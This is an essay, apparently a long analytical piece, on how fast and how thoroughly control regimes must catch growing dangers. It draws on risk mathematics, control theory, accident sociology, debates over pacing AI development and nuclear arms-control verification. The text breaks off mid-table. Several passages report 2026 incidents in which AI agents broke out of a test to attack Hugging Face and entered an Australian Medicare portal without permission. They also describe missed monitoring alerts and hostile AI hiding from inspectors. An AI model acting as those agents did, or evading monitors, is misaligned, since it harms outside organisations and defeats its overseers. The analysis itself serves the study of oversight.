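The curve starts with one actor, who has a 0.00001 chance per year of causing a global catastrophe. The exponent is meant to be the total exposure in actor-years, but it multiplies the current number of actors by the whole elapsed time, as if everybody with access today had had it from the beginning. If the number of actors doubled every two years, there would be 1,024 after 20 years, and multiplying would give 20,480 actor-years. But most of those actors would be recent arrivals, and adding up the number of actors over time gives about 2,950. The curve also grows faster than Shovelain and Turchin intended, because e^(0.5x) doubles every 1.4 years.

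They nearly found the first error themselves. The draft also has a correct formula, which multiplies the chances of survival over all the small steps of time, but beside it is a question about where the product sign comes from and why they can't simply put the growing number into the old equation. *Survival Analysis Revisited* (2025) explains the standard mathematics. To survive a period, one has to survive every moment of it, so the chances multiply. As the steps become shorter, the product approaches exp(−H), where H is the yearly risk summed over time. Sotos calculates this sum for a growing number of actors in an appendix to a revision dated November 2018, the same month as the draft.

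With one actor at the start, a yearly risk p for each actor and a growth rate k, the corrected formula for the accumulated risk is:

P(T) = 1 − exp(−p(e^(kT) − 1)/k)

For a doubling every two years, k is about 0.35. The table shows what each correction does.

| Version of the model | 10% risk after | 95% risk after |
|---|---|---|
| Curve in the draft | 13 years | 19 years |
| Two-year doubling, exponent unchanged | 18 years | 27 years |
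| Two-year doubling, actors summed over time | 24 years | 33 years |
| The same, with 99% interception | 37 years | 47 years |

Shovelain and Turchin's main conclusion, that the risk is concentrated in one "dangerous decade", still holds after the correction. The risk rises from 10 to 95 per cent in about ten years, but only after a delay of more than two decades. Their own curve also has a delay, which their table doesn't show because its first row, labelled 2020, is already year 10 of the curve.

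The starting values are invented, so the dates are not forecasts. If each actor were ten times less dangerous, the corrected curve would move about 6.6 years later. A change in the growth rate can matter more. Shovelain and Turchin point out that wealth in the United States is so unequal that halving a price might triple the number of people who can afford something. At that rate, if prices halved every two years, the number of actors would triple every two years, and the risk would reach 10 per cent after about 16 years instead of 24.

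The model would have about 100,000 actors by year 33, fewer than the geneticists Sotos counted, so there would be enough people. Its assumption that all actors are alike is less convincing. The hobbyists who gain access later may be more careless than the first laboratories, or may have much weaker equipment. Sotos notes that protective technology could also reduce the number of people able to do serious harm. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), an economic model of AI and extinction, considers yearly risks that rise only linearly while the economy grows exponentially, and others that level off.

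Two other parts of the draft need correcting. In one version, each actor's chance of causing a catastrophe also grows, so fast that catastrophe becomes almost certain within a single doubling. But each actor's chance passes 100 per cent after about three years, which is impossible, so the sudden jump deserves little weight. Shovelain and Turchin also ask whether they can add up the risks from different technologies. *Universal Doomsday* (2013) multiplies the chances of surviving each threat, which is correct if the threats are independent. Ten threats of 20 per cent each would add up to an impossible 200 per cent, whereas multiplying the chances of survival gives a total risk of 89 per cent.

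In the corrected model, a constant interception rate of 99 per cent delays the dangerous decade by only about 13 years. That rate cuts the risk from each actor to a hundredth, but the number of actors grows a hundredfold in that time. Raising the rate to 99.9 per cent would add another 6.6 years. The yearly risk would still rise unless the share of precursors that control misses halved every two years. An inspectorate that starts by intercepting 99 per cent would need to intercept 99.97 per cent after ten years and 99.999 per cent after twenty.

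### A lifetime budget of risk

At a constant risk of 1 per cent a year, the chance of surviving a century is 37 per cent, and the chance of surviving a thousand years is about one in 23,000. Eubanks (2008), in *Survival Strategies*, asks what anything from the data on a hard drive to a civilisation needs in order to last. If the yearly risk is constant, however small, the chance of surviving forever is zero. That chance stays above zero only if the risks of all future years add up to a finite total.

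For example, if the risk started at 1 per cent a year and fell by a tenth of its value every year, the whole future would be about as dangerous as ten years at a constant 1 per cent, and the total risk would be just under 10 per cent. Similarly, in studies of patients, some never suffer the event if the summed risk stays finite. Statisticians usually call their share the "cure fraction" (*Is there a cap on longevity?*, 2021).

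There is a chance of surviving indefinitely only if the yearly risks add up to a finite total, and they may not do so even if the yearly risk approaches zero. If the risk is 1 per cent in the first year, half of that in the second, a third of it in the third and so on, the total grows without limit. But it grows so slowly that the chance of surviving a million years is about 87 per cent. The condition is therefore a poor test of a regime that has to work for 50 years. It is more useful for showing whether a regime is reducing the danger permanently or only postponing it.

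If precursors double every two years, control must cut the share it misses by slightly more than half in the same time to meet the condition. If it cuts that share by 60 per cent, each two-year period is four-fifths as dangerous as the one before, and all the periods together are five times as dangerous as the first. If it cuts the share by only 50 per cent, every period is as dangerous as the first, and the total grows without limit. No inspectorate could keep improving at the faster rate indefinitely, since it would soon be allowed only one miss in many millions. In the long run, the number of precursors has to stop growing, or the ones that control misses have to become less dangerous.

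### Failures that come together

Several layers of control can together reach a high interception rate if they fail independently. Four such layers that each stop 90 per cent of precursors would let through only one in 10,000. That interception rate, 99.99 per cent, is higher than the first example requires. But if one precursor in 1,000 has a feature that defeats all four layers, perhaps because they rely on the same log files, the combined rate falls to 99.89 per cent and the risk over 50 years rises from about 0.5 to 5 per cent.

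In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) examine whether methods for keeping AI systems safe would fail together. If ten methods each fail one time in ten, the chance that all of them fail is one in ten billion when failures are independent, but one in ten when the methods always fail together. Dung and Mai compared seven methods with seven conditions in which a method might fail, such as a sudden jump in AI capabilities or developers being unwilling to make sacrifices for safety. They tentatively conclude that the methods share many weaknesses, though by no means all. The comparison was theoretical and did not measure any correlations, but it still gives a good reason to prefer a mediocre safeguard that fails for different reasons to a better one that fails together with the rest.

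Eubanks gives the example of somebody who stores her data on hard drives, adds one new copy every year and replaces any drive that breaks. Even if each drive has a 50 per cent chance of failing in any year, the data have a 29 per cent chance of lasting forever. But if each year there is also a constant chance, however small, that a single event destroys all the drives, the chance of lasting forever is zero again.

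Precursors may not be independent either. In July 2026, for example, about 700 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents joined the same attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. A hundred dangerous events in one afternoon can overwhelm an inspectorate that would easily handle a hundred in a month. They may also do more harm together than separately. Shovelain and Turchin warn that many smaller catastrophes at the same time could amount to a global one. In the formula, q would then rise with the number of simultaneous misses.

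The value of q is the weakest part of the calculation, because nobody has seen enough near-catastrophes to measure it. Nuclear engineers face a similar problem with meltdowns. They break an accident into steps, estimate the chance of each, and combine the estimates, allowing for causes that affect several steps. A regulator could try this for AI, but would have far less experience with most of the steps.

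Designing for the most likely value of q can be a serious mistake. Suppose experts see a 90 per cent chance that q is 0.00001 and a 10 per cent chance that it is 0.01. Intercepting 98 per cent of 1,000 precursors a year keeps the risk of catastrophe over 50 years to 1 per cent if the lower value is right. If the higher value is right, a catastrophe is almost certain. The overall risk is therefore about 11 per cent, and nearly all of it comes from the case the experts consider unlikely.

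The formula also treats c and q as constant, although people learn from accidents. If q is 0.001, the chance of surviving the first hundred misses is about 90 per cent, so an inspectorate that investigated each one would have plenty of opportunity to improve. Sotos leaves near misses out of his model, which makes it too pessimistic if people learn from them. But people can learn only from misses they notice, and they may stop worrying after a long run of harmless ones. Learning also helps less if q is large, because there is less opportunity for it. With a q of 0.5, the chance of surviving even five misses is about 3 per cent.

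Shovelain and Turchin raise the grimmer possibility that a smaller catastrophe could stop technological progress before a larger one becomes possible. They cite an estimate that such smaller catastrophes are two to three times more likely. Such a halt might limit the risk of extinction, but it would not count as a success for control.

### Sharing the burden

All these calculations put the burden on stopping precursors. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, divide it among three layers of defence. Prevention keeps a catastrophe from starting, response keeps it from becoming global, and resilience allows enough people to survive and rebuild. The risk of extinction is the product of three probabilities:

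p = c·g·e

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues define c as the chance that a danger gets past prevention, so it is closer to the share that control misses than to the interception rate. The other two factors are g, the chance that the resulting catastrophe becomes global, and e, the chance that a global catastrophe ends in extinction. Halving any of the three halves the extinction risk, so they advise decision-makers to ask which one they can halve the most times with the money they have. The cheapest improvements in any layer eventually run out, so a large budget should usually be spread across all three.

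In the interception formula, q depends on both response and resilience. Suppose that better emergency plans make a missed precursor ten times less likely to cause a global catastrophe, and that shelters and food stores make such a catastrophe ten times less likely to end in extinction. If extinction is the outcome to avoid, q falls from 0.001 to 0.00001, and the required interception rate falls from 99.98 to 98 per cent. About 20 misses a year would then be acceptable, instead of one every five years. Since food stores do not threaten anyone's freedom, this is a strong argument against relying on surveillance alone.

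How much the other layers help depends on what people want to avoid. Shelters reduce the risk of extinction, but they do little to prevent the death of a tenth of humanity. One of the layers may also be almost useless against a particular danger. A large asteroid that hits the Earth is almost certain to cause a global catastrophe, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would instead spend the money on deflecting asteroids and securing food.

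The formula does not require the layers to be independent, because each probability assumes that the earlier layers have already failed. But it is easy to be too optimistic about the later probabilities. An AI system that escaped the inspectors' notice may have done so by hiding its activity, and it could hide from the emergency team in the same way. A catastrophe can also damage the defences against the next one. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give the example of a terrorist attack on one airport that sent so many aircraft to another that planes there had to taxi on the runway used for takeoff. Two of them collided in the deadliest accident in aviation history.

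The argument for sharing the burden is weakest for a hostile AI system. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues consider an AI agent that kills people to stop them from interfering with its goals. They class this as an "agency risk", in which somebody or something deliberately tries to reach everyone. Such an agent could anticipate the survivors' plans and act against them. If it could also defeat every response, q would be close to 1, and the allowance over fifty years would fall from ten misses to a 1 per cent chance of a single miss.

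## How fast control must work

An inspectorate could notice every dangerous event and still fail by acting too late. Turchin's requirement that control exceed the level of accidents can therefore also be read as requiring that response time be shorter than available time. Response time runs from the first detectable sign of a precursor to a completed intervention, including the time people need to detect the sign and decide what to do. Available time runs from the same sign to the point after which nobody can stop the harm. On this reading, the interception rate is the share of precursors for which the response is fast enough.

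### Nine days

Suppose an AI program is copying itself without permission, and the number of copies doubles every day. Inspectors need seven days to notice, one day to decide and one day to act. By then a single copy has become 2⁹, or 512. If the inspectors can remove at most 100 copies, they had to finish within about 6.6 days, so they are more than two days late.

In general, if the harm starts at size N₀, doubles every D days and becomes unstoppable at size N, then:

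available time = D · log₂(N / N₀)

As with Naito's growing workloads, extra capacity adds little time, while slower growth adds much more. Inspectors who could remove 1,000 copies instead of 100 would have only 3.3 more days. If the copies doubled every two days instead of daily, inspectors who could remove 100 would have 13.3 days, and those who took nine days to respond would face about 23 copies instead of 512. More sensitive detection also helps. If the inspectors' software can't detect fewer than 16 copies, they get the first sign on day 4 and have only 2.6 days left.

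The condition has to hold in each case, and an average can hide failures. Suppose the available time is always ten days. The inspectors respond in five days in nine cases out of ten, but the tenth takes thirty because the official who must sign the order is away. Their average response time is 7.5 days, yet they respond too late to one precursor in ten.

Some harms leave almost no time to respond, as in Bostrom's scenario where a recipe for mass destruction is published. In such cases, a regime has to respond to an earlier sign, such as the start of the research, or require permission before the work begins.

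### How often to look

Copying that starts just after an inspection goes unnoticed until the next one, so the longest detection delay is the interval between inspections. The table adds two days to this delay for deciding and acting, and still assumes that the number of copies doubles daily.

| Inspections | Longest response time | Growth by then |
|---|---|---|
| Every 30 days | 32 days | 4.3 billion-fold |
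| Weekly | 9 days | 512-fold |
| Daily | 3 days | 8-fold |
| Hourly | 2 days and 1 hour | 4.1-fold |

Going from weekly to daily inspections greatly shortens the inspectorate's response time, but going from daily to hourly shortens it only a little more, because by then deciding and acting take up most of the time. The longest workable interval between inspections is the available time minus the two days needed to decide and act. With 6.6 days available, the inspectorate has to inspect at least every 4.6 days.

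The average delay makes weekly inspection look more effective than it is. If the copying starts at a random moment, inspectors notice it after 3.5 days on average and stop it after 5.5, by which time one copy would have become about 45. But the average number of copies when they stop it is about 105, because a late discovery adds far more copies than an early one prevents.

The table also assumes that every inspection finds the copies. If each one has an even chance of missing them, one case in eight goes undetected through three visits and so lasts more than two weeks. A bigger problem for the calculation is that people who want to hide something can start the day after a visit, which makes the longest delay the usual one. Unannounced visits at irregular intervals prevent this.

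### The data-rate theorem

The data-rate theorem in control engineering gives the minimum information a controller needs per step to contain something that grows. If a process multiplies its error by a at every step, and a is greater than 1, no controller can stabilise it with fewer than log₂(a) bits per step. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* and the other papers below describe several versions of the theorem. *Rate-cost tradeoffs in control* (2016) credits Tatikonda and Mitter with extending it to systems in which several quantities grow at once, and Nair and Evans with showing that the same condition holds for disturbances of unlimited size.

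To illustrate the proof, suppose a remote pilot has to keep a drone above a landing mark. If a is 2, the drone's distance from the mark doubles each second unless she corrects it. She knows only that the drone is within a strip one metre wide, and a second later that strip is two metres wide. One yes-or-no answer, such as whether the drone is in the left half, narrows the strip back to one metre, and she can steer as if the drone were in the middle of whichever half it is in. One bit per second, which is log₂(2), is therefore just enough.

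If a is 8, the strip grows from one metre to eight in a second, and she needs three yes-or-no answers to narrow it back to one. With only two answers per second, the strip would double every second and be more than a kilometre wide after ten. No code can prevent this, because two bits can distinguish only four cases, and a quarter of eight metres is two metres.

A real drone also has to cope with wind. If gusts widen the strip by another ten centimetres every second and a is 2, one bit per second is no longer enough, and the strip keeps widening. With two bits per second, it shrinks to five centimetres. This is why the theorem usually requires slightly more than log₂(a) bits.

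When several quantities grow independently, the bits needed to control each one add up. A process with one error that doubles and another that grows eightfold needs 1 + 3 = 4 bits per step. Errors that die out on their own need none. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) recounts a similar result for nonlinear systems close to an equilibrium. *Stabilizing a system with an unbounded random gain* (2018) describes a strategy that can stabilise a system whose growth is unpredictable, so the pilot may not need to know the growth rate in advance.

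An inspectorate could easily meet the theorem's requirement, taken literally. If unauthorised copies multiply by eight every day, it needs three bits of information a day, and one page of an inspector's report contains thousands. But most of those bits, even if accurate, may be about the wrong thing, such as a building's electricity use. The pilot, by contrast, gets exactly the answers she needs from an honest source.

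She can also push the drone as hard as necessary, so a fixed delay makes her errors larger but never stops her from bringing the drone back. Inspectors who can remove only 100 copies have no such option once there are 512. Their information is therefore much more likely to be late or irrelevant than too short.

The faster a danger grows, the more often the people monitoring it need relevant information, so a reporting schedule that was once adequate can become inadequate without being changed. If a danger that doubled every month starts doubling every week, each monthly report will cover about four doublings instead of one.

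### When people can't keep up

*Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed*, by the research group AI Impacts, applies the same concern to society as a whole. The group argues that advanced AI may cause very rapid changes in technology and society. People need time to notice problems, understand them and choose a response, so faster changes leave them with less control. AI Impacts compares this to a car's stopping distance, since even perfect brakes are useless to a driver who has no time to react. Eventually events could move so fast that people have hardly any part in them, and a future that people don't help to choose is likely to be bad for them.

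"Speed" can mean several things. AI systems may act faster than the people they replace, or developers may produce new systems faster than comparable technologies were produced in the past. AI may also speed up other inventions, such as weapons, or the social changes that follow. A regulator could cope with one kind of speed and not another. For example, an automatic switch may stop a fast-acting program in a second, but it can't help a parliament that needs three years to understand a new weapon.

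AI Impacts itself lists several objections, the most serious being that AI also speeds up detecting and responding to dangers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) provides some evidence for this. It reports that AI helped the company detect the July attack and that AI agents analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. The company first tried commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they couldn't tell a defender from an attacker, so it switched to a model it could run on its own computers.

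Whether AI can speed up defense enough depends on the slowest part of the response. Suppose an attack takes ten days, defenders need five days to detect it, and an official needs one day to approve the countermeasures. The defenders have four days to spare. If AI makes both the attack and the detection ten times faster, the attack takes one day and detection takes half a day. But if the official still needs a day, the response takes a day and a half, which is longer than the attack. AI on the defending side solves the problem only if people let it make some of the decisions or make those decisions themselves in advance.

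Another objection is that deliberate steering may never have mattered much to the survival of civilisations. This fairly challenges the argument's last step, because societies have survived many changes that nobody planned. The objection is weaker against the narrower claim about accidents, because a runaway program will keep running if nobody has time to stop it.

### Too early or too late

David Collingridge described a similar difficulty on the scale of decades in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can easily change a new technology but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that change is slow and expensive. A town that planned its streets in 1910 could have limited cars at little cost, but few people foresaw the traffic and smog. Fifty years later both were obvious, but half the town could get to work only by car. In the terms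 used here, the available time runs out before the first clear sign appears.

The history of leaded petrol counts against both halves of the dilemma. Doctors warned about the lead in the 1920s, when companies had only just begun to add it, so some knowledge existed at the start. Governments banned it decades later, so they still had the power to change course. Often knowledge grows while power shrinks, and for a period in between people have enough of both. But the petrol case is reassuring only for harms that a society can survive for decades. It also shows that people can miss the early opportunity to act even after a warning.

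Collingridge advised choosing technologies that remain easy to correct and keeping alternatives available, rather than giving up on control. Some AI models are easier to correct than others. If a model runs only on a company's own servers, the company can withdraw it within a day, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

### Tightly coupled systems

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow explained why some systems leave their operators little time to respond. In a tightly coupled system, one step follows another quickly, there is little slack, and nobody can easily pause or isolate a part. A university is loosely coupled, because students can still attend afternoon lectures if the morning's lecturer is ill. A nuclear reactor is both tightly coupled and complex, by which Perrow meant that parts can interact in ways that neither designers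 nor operators expect.

Complexity and tight coupling are each manageable alone. When a system has both, complexity means operators need longer to work out what is happening before they can respond, and tight coupling gives them less time to do it. At Three Mile Island in 1979, a relief valve stuck open while an indicator led the operators to think it was closed. They mistakenly reduced the emergency cooling, and more than two hours passed before somebody shut off the leak. Perrow concluded that serious accidents in such systems are bound to happen occasionally, and that extra safety devices may make matters worse by adding complexity.

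Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, objected that some organisations run such systems with very few accidents. On an aircraft carrier, planes land minutes apart on a moving deck among fuel and weapons. The crews manage this by training constantly, checking one another's work and letting even junior sailors stop a landing. This is good evidence that an organisation can greatly cut its response time. But the crews practise the same operation thousands of times and know what a failed landing looks like, whereas the staff of an AI company may have to recognise a kind of failure that no one has seen before.

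Designers can loosen the coupling instead. For example, a company could run each group of AI agents on separate equipment so that staff can stop one group without stopping the rest. This is usually more expensive and less convenient, which is probably why companies share equipment.

### Two incidents in 2026

In two incidents in the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents entered other organisations' systems without permission. Documents from the organisations involved show how long each stage of the response took. The table separates detection from attribution, which means finding out who or what was responsible.

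| Stage | Attack on Hugging Face (11 to 13 July) | Access to the Medicare portal (18 June) |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Hugging Face by 16 July; OpenAI had an alert on 19 July | OpenAI by 12 August; the Australian agency on 11 September |
| Attribution | 20 July | Immediate, since OpenAI found the access in its own records |
| Decision | OpenAI began to stop the tests less than six hours after the alert | 15 September |
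| Containment | Hugging Face by 16 July; OpenAI from 19 to 29 July | 15 September |

OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack, published in August, describes how agents went outside an internal test of their hacking skills. They went from running code on one of Hugging Face's machines to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. Confining the damage to the first machine would have required stopping them in less time than that.

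Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had removed the intruder, closed the weaknesses and replaced the affected credentials, although it did not yet know which AI model was behind the attack. A victim can therefore contain an attack without attributing it, but only someone who knows where the agents are can stop them at the source. The same tests were still running at OpenAI, where agents gained further access to the company's own systems on 19 July.

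OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert at 12:03 UTC that day, and staff began stopping the tests five hours and 34 minutes later. The next day, nine days after the attack began, they found credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced after the attack, and concluded that the two companies were probably investigating the same incident. The harm did not double daily over those nine days, so the example's 512-fold growth does not describe this case. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work with the family of models that drove the attack, but it then found another version, which it shut down on 29 July.

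OpenAI's staff acted fairly quickly once they took the alert of 19 July seriously, but the larger failure came earlier. Around 26 May, a team had noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to the same kind of test, but those on call advised against stopping it as unnecessary. After another alert on 5 July, staff discovered that agents had taken over an internal service. They took it offline and made repairs, and the tests resumed on 7 July, four days before the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarised the report as an account of warning signs that OpenAI missed or did not act on.

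OpenAI estimates in hindsight that the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. If staff had then responded as fast as they did on 19 July, they would have had ample time to act before the break-in. But the estimate only concerns detection, and on 27 June staff had an alert and misjudged it. OpenAI also plans to end a test automatically if nobody answers an alert within a short period. This would help when staff are absent, but less when someone answers and decides to let the test continue, so the company's planned rules on which behavior must trigger a response matter at least as much.

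The incident involving Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, unfolded much more slowly. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the timing from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament in November. An OpenAI agent that had been researching medical spending entered the portal that publishes Medicare statistics early on 19 June, Australian time (18 June in the United States). OpenAI's security team had documented the access by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs. On 10 September, the company emailed a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare.

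The agency's staff read the email almost 36 hours later, because they checked the inbox once a day. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline at six that evening. The prime minister's office learned of the incident on 19 September, nine days after the email.

The agency closed the portal 88 days after the agent gained access, counting by Australian dates. OpenAI took up to 54 of those days to discover the access and another 29 to report it, and the agency took five to act. A legal deadline for reporting could have shortened the 29 days but not the 54. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI said it wanted to finish its investigation before giving agencies a detailed account, but admitted it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. A preliminary warning would have let the agency close the portal while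 OpenAI was still checking the details.

No response of this kind could have prevented the access, which was over before anyone knew about it. A faster response would have reduced the time in which someone else could exploit the same weakness. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and Services Australia rated the incident low impact. With a more harmful agent, the 54 days before detection would have been the most dangerous period.

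### Slowing development

If people can't respond faster, they can try to make the danger grow more slowly. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, opens his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* by comparing political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. Suppose a danger doubles every four months and a parliament needs two years to pass a law. The danger grows 64-fold in that time. If it doubled every eight months, it would grow only eightfold. If growth paused once for six months and then resumed at the old pace, the danger would grow about 23-fold.

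In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called in September for slower improvement of AI capabilities so that safety work could keep up. The essay links to *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of July 2026. Amodei's reasons were that AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and that the Hugging Face attack had shown what a group of misaligned agents could do. He feared that within six to twelve months such a group might be able to take over much of the internet. He thought an "extra year or two" before models became critically capable could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it for safety research.

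His plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order. AI companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would seek a wider agreement that included authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step. Without the evaluators, nobody could check whether a company was keeping to an agreed pace, though the evaluators would not slow anything down themselves.

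In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed at the end of November that legislation include speed limits to keep AI from improving itself without human involvement. Anthropic voluntarily adopted a small version of these limits. For 14 days after training a model that advances the state of the art, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) found the offer so inadequate that it nearly left him speechless. He had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's first essay to a suggestion of slowing to 50. He now thought slowing to 85 was a closer comparison. Häggström assumes that six more generations of models separate the start of rapid self-improvement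 from the dangerous level, which he considers optimistic. Six waiting periods total 84 days, the same length as the time between the Medicare access on 18 June and OpenAI's email to the Australian government.

Amodei presents the waiting period as an experiment and a first small step, so it would be unfair to judge it as a complete policy. Still, OpenAI needed up to 54 days to find the Medicare access in its own records, and a 14-day wait would have ended long before then. Anthropic's wait also does not cover tests like the one where the Hugging Face attack began.

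Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. He wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international agreement. If the negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. He thinks AI can be built safely, expects great benefits from it, and doesn't want authoritarian states to build it first.

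Others reject even a moderate slowdown. According to *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto's newsletter article on the September essay, President Trump refused, saying "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. The essay gives some basis for this suspicion, since Amodei presents coordinated pacing as a way to gain time without giving up commercial advantage or the American lead.

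The rivalry also limits how much time one country can gain by stopping alone. If the leading country is six months ahead and stops, it gains at most six months before its rival reaches the same level. Lifland says the American lead is nowhere near long enough. Trump's answer is to keep racing, which protects the lead but doesn't give anyone more time to respond to an accident. An agreement between the two countries could provide more time, if each could find out soon enough that the other had sped up again.

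## How arms control decides whether monitoring is good enough

Governments have argued since 1946 about how soon they need to learn that a rival is breaking a nuclear agreement. Inspectors can't see everything, so governments had to decide how much inspectors could miss, and how late they could detect a violation, before an agreement became too risky to sign. American officials wrote several standards for this, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear plants, expressed a similar one in kilograms, days and percentages.

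### Owning the mines

*A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) was the earliest serious attempt to set out how such control might work. The United States had already promised to seek it, and five consultants to the State Department wrote the report. One of them, Robert Oppenheimer, had directed the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. The study is usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report, after Dean Acheson, whose committee directed the work, and David Lilienthal, who chaired the consultants.

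*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* calls it "unrealistic" to rely on a simple agreement in which all nations outlaw atomic weapons and international inspectors check that they obey. It did not consider inspection enough to make such an agreement safe. Better instruments would not have changed this judgment, because the early stages of making reactor fuel and making a bomb are much the same, so inspectors would have to work out what a government intended to do with its uranium. Rival governments would also keep expanding their plants in case the agreement collapsed. The report concludes that this rivalry made inspection "unworkable as a sole means of control".

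The 1946 Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed that an international authority take over the dangerous activities, such as mining uranium and producing plutonium, and leave nations the safer ones, such as medical research. This would make inspection much easier, because any uranium mine not run by the authority would be a violation, whatever its owner said it was for. If nations were allowed to run mines, inspectors would have to trace every tonne of ore from them.

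A government could still seize the authority's plants on its own territory, so the consultants wanted to spread the plants among many countries to keep any single seizure from giving a decisive lead. International ownership could not guarantee that nobody would build a bomb, but it would replace slow, secret cheating with a seizure that could not be hidden, which would give other countries time to react. The plan required governments to give up far more than they were willing to, and Baruch's version failed at the United Nations, but the idea of changing what is permitted so that cheating is easier to recognise has outlasted it.

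### After detection

Early arms control talks concentrated on how to detect violations. In *After Detection – What?* (1961), Fred Iklé, who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, asked what a government would do once it had detected one. He argued that the risk of discovery deters a government from cheating only if it expects the other side's response to outweigh what it would gain.

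Suppose a government would gain 10 points from a secret weapons programme. Inspectors have a 90 per cent chance of detecting it, and a firm response would cost the government 30 points. If a response is certain to follow detection, the government can expect to lose 17 points overall, so it has good reason to keep the agreement. If it thinks the chance of a response is only one in five, it can expect to gain 4.6 points. Perfect detection would only reduce that gain to 4 points. In this example, better detection cannot deter the government unless it believes the chance of a response is at least one in three.

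Iklé saw several reasons why a government might not respond to a violation. The evidence may be ambiguous, or may come from spies whom the government doesn't want to expose. Rearming is expensive, and voters may prefer to believe the agreement is working. The leaders who signed it would have to admit that it had failed. He also thought governments placed too much hope in world opinion, which rarely forces anyone to give up a weapon. The Allies' commission in Germany had faced a similar problem in the 1920s. The Allies knew about much of Germany's rearmament but did little about it.

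His argument also has a hopeful side, because a government that prepares its response in advance can deter cheating even with mediocre inspectors.

### Adequate, effective and timely

American officials later included the response in their definitions of adequate verification. The SALT II treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1979, was to limit each side to 2,250 long-range missile launchers and bombers. It had no on-site inspections, so each side relied on satellites and listening posts. Harold Brown, the US secretary of defence, told the Senate that verification was "adequate" if the United States could detect any evasion large enough to pose a significant risk, and do so in time to mount a sufficient response. By this standard, verification would still be adequate if the Soviet Union could hide 20 launchers, because they would add less than 1 per cent to its forces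 and the United States would not need to do much about them.

Critics thought that this excused too much. The Heritage Foundation, in *The Verification Issue*, attacked the assumptions that secret violations would bring only insignificant advantages and that the ability to observe Soviet forces was much the same as the ability to detect cheating. One of its main examples was the SS-25, a Soviet missile that the United States considered a forbidden new type and the Soviet government called a permitted modernisation of an older missile. Part of the dispute concerned throw-weight, which SIPRI noted was hard to measure precisely. Both governments knew that the missile existed, so the example shows less about hidden weapons than about rules that required more precise measurements than the instruments could provide.

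The Reagan administration promised "effective" verification instead. Paul Nitze, an arms control negotiator who had opposed SALT II, explained the term in 1988 at the Senate hearings on the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. He said that if the Soviet Union exceeded the treaty's limits in any militarily significant way, the United States had to be able to detect the violation in time to respond effectively and deny the Soviet Union the benefit. The CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence on INF Monitoring* defines the purpose of verification in similar terms and adds that the ability to detect and respond deters violations.

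This is hardly stricter in substance than Brown's standard, since both tolerate small violations and require detecting larger ones in time to respond. The treaty itself made the greater difference, because it banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres and let inspectors visit missile sites. A single confirmed missile proves a violation of a total ban, whereas proving a violation of a limit of 2,250 requires counting the rest. The consultants of 1946 had wanted the same advantage when they proposed banning national uranium mines.

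The INF Treaty also shows how a regime can stop meeting its own standard. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2020), on-site inspections ended in May 2001, ten years after the two sides had eliminated the missiles, although the ban continued indefinitely. American officials became aware of a Russian violation only after 2010, and in December 2017 the United States was still announcing how it would respond. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* describes the options, which included new American missiles and withdrawal from arms control agreements. Several analysts warned that withdrawal could harm American security by removing all limits on Russia's nuclear forces. When the United States left the treaty in August 2019, it had known of the violation for years but had not denied Russia the benefit.

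A third American standard concerns nuclear material rather than missiles. Reprocessing separates plutonium from spent reactor fuel, and a country can use the plutonium in new fuel or in a bomb. Some countries need American consent to reprocess certain fuel. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978, before giving that consent, officials must give "foremost consideration" to whether the United States would receive timely warning of any diversion. The warning has to come well before a state without nuclear weapons could turn the material into an explosive device.

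| Standard | What monitors must detect | How early | What must still be possible |
|---|---|---|---|
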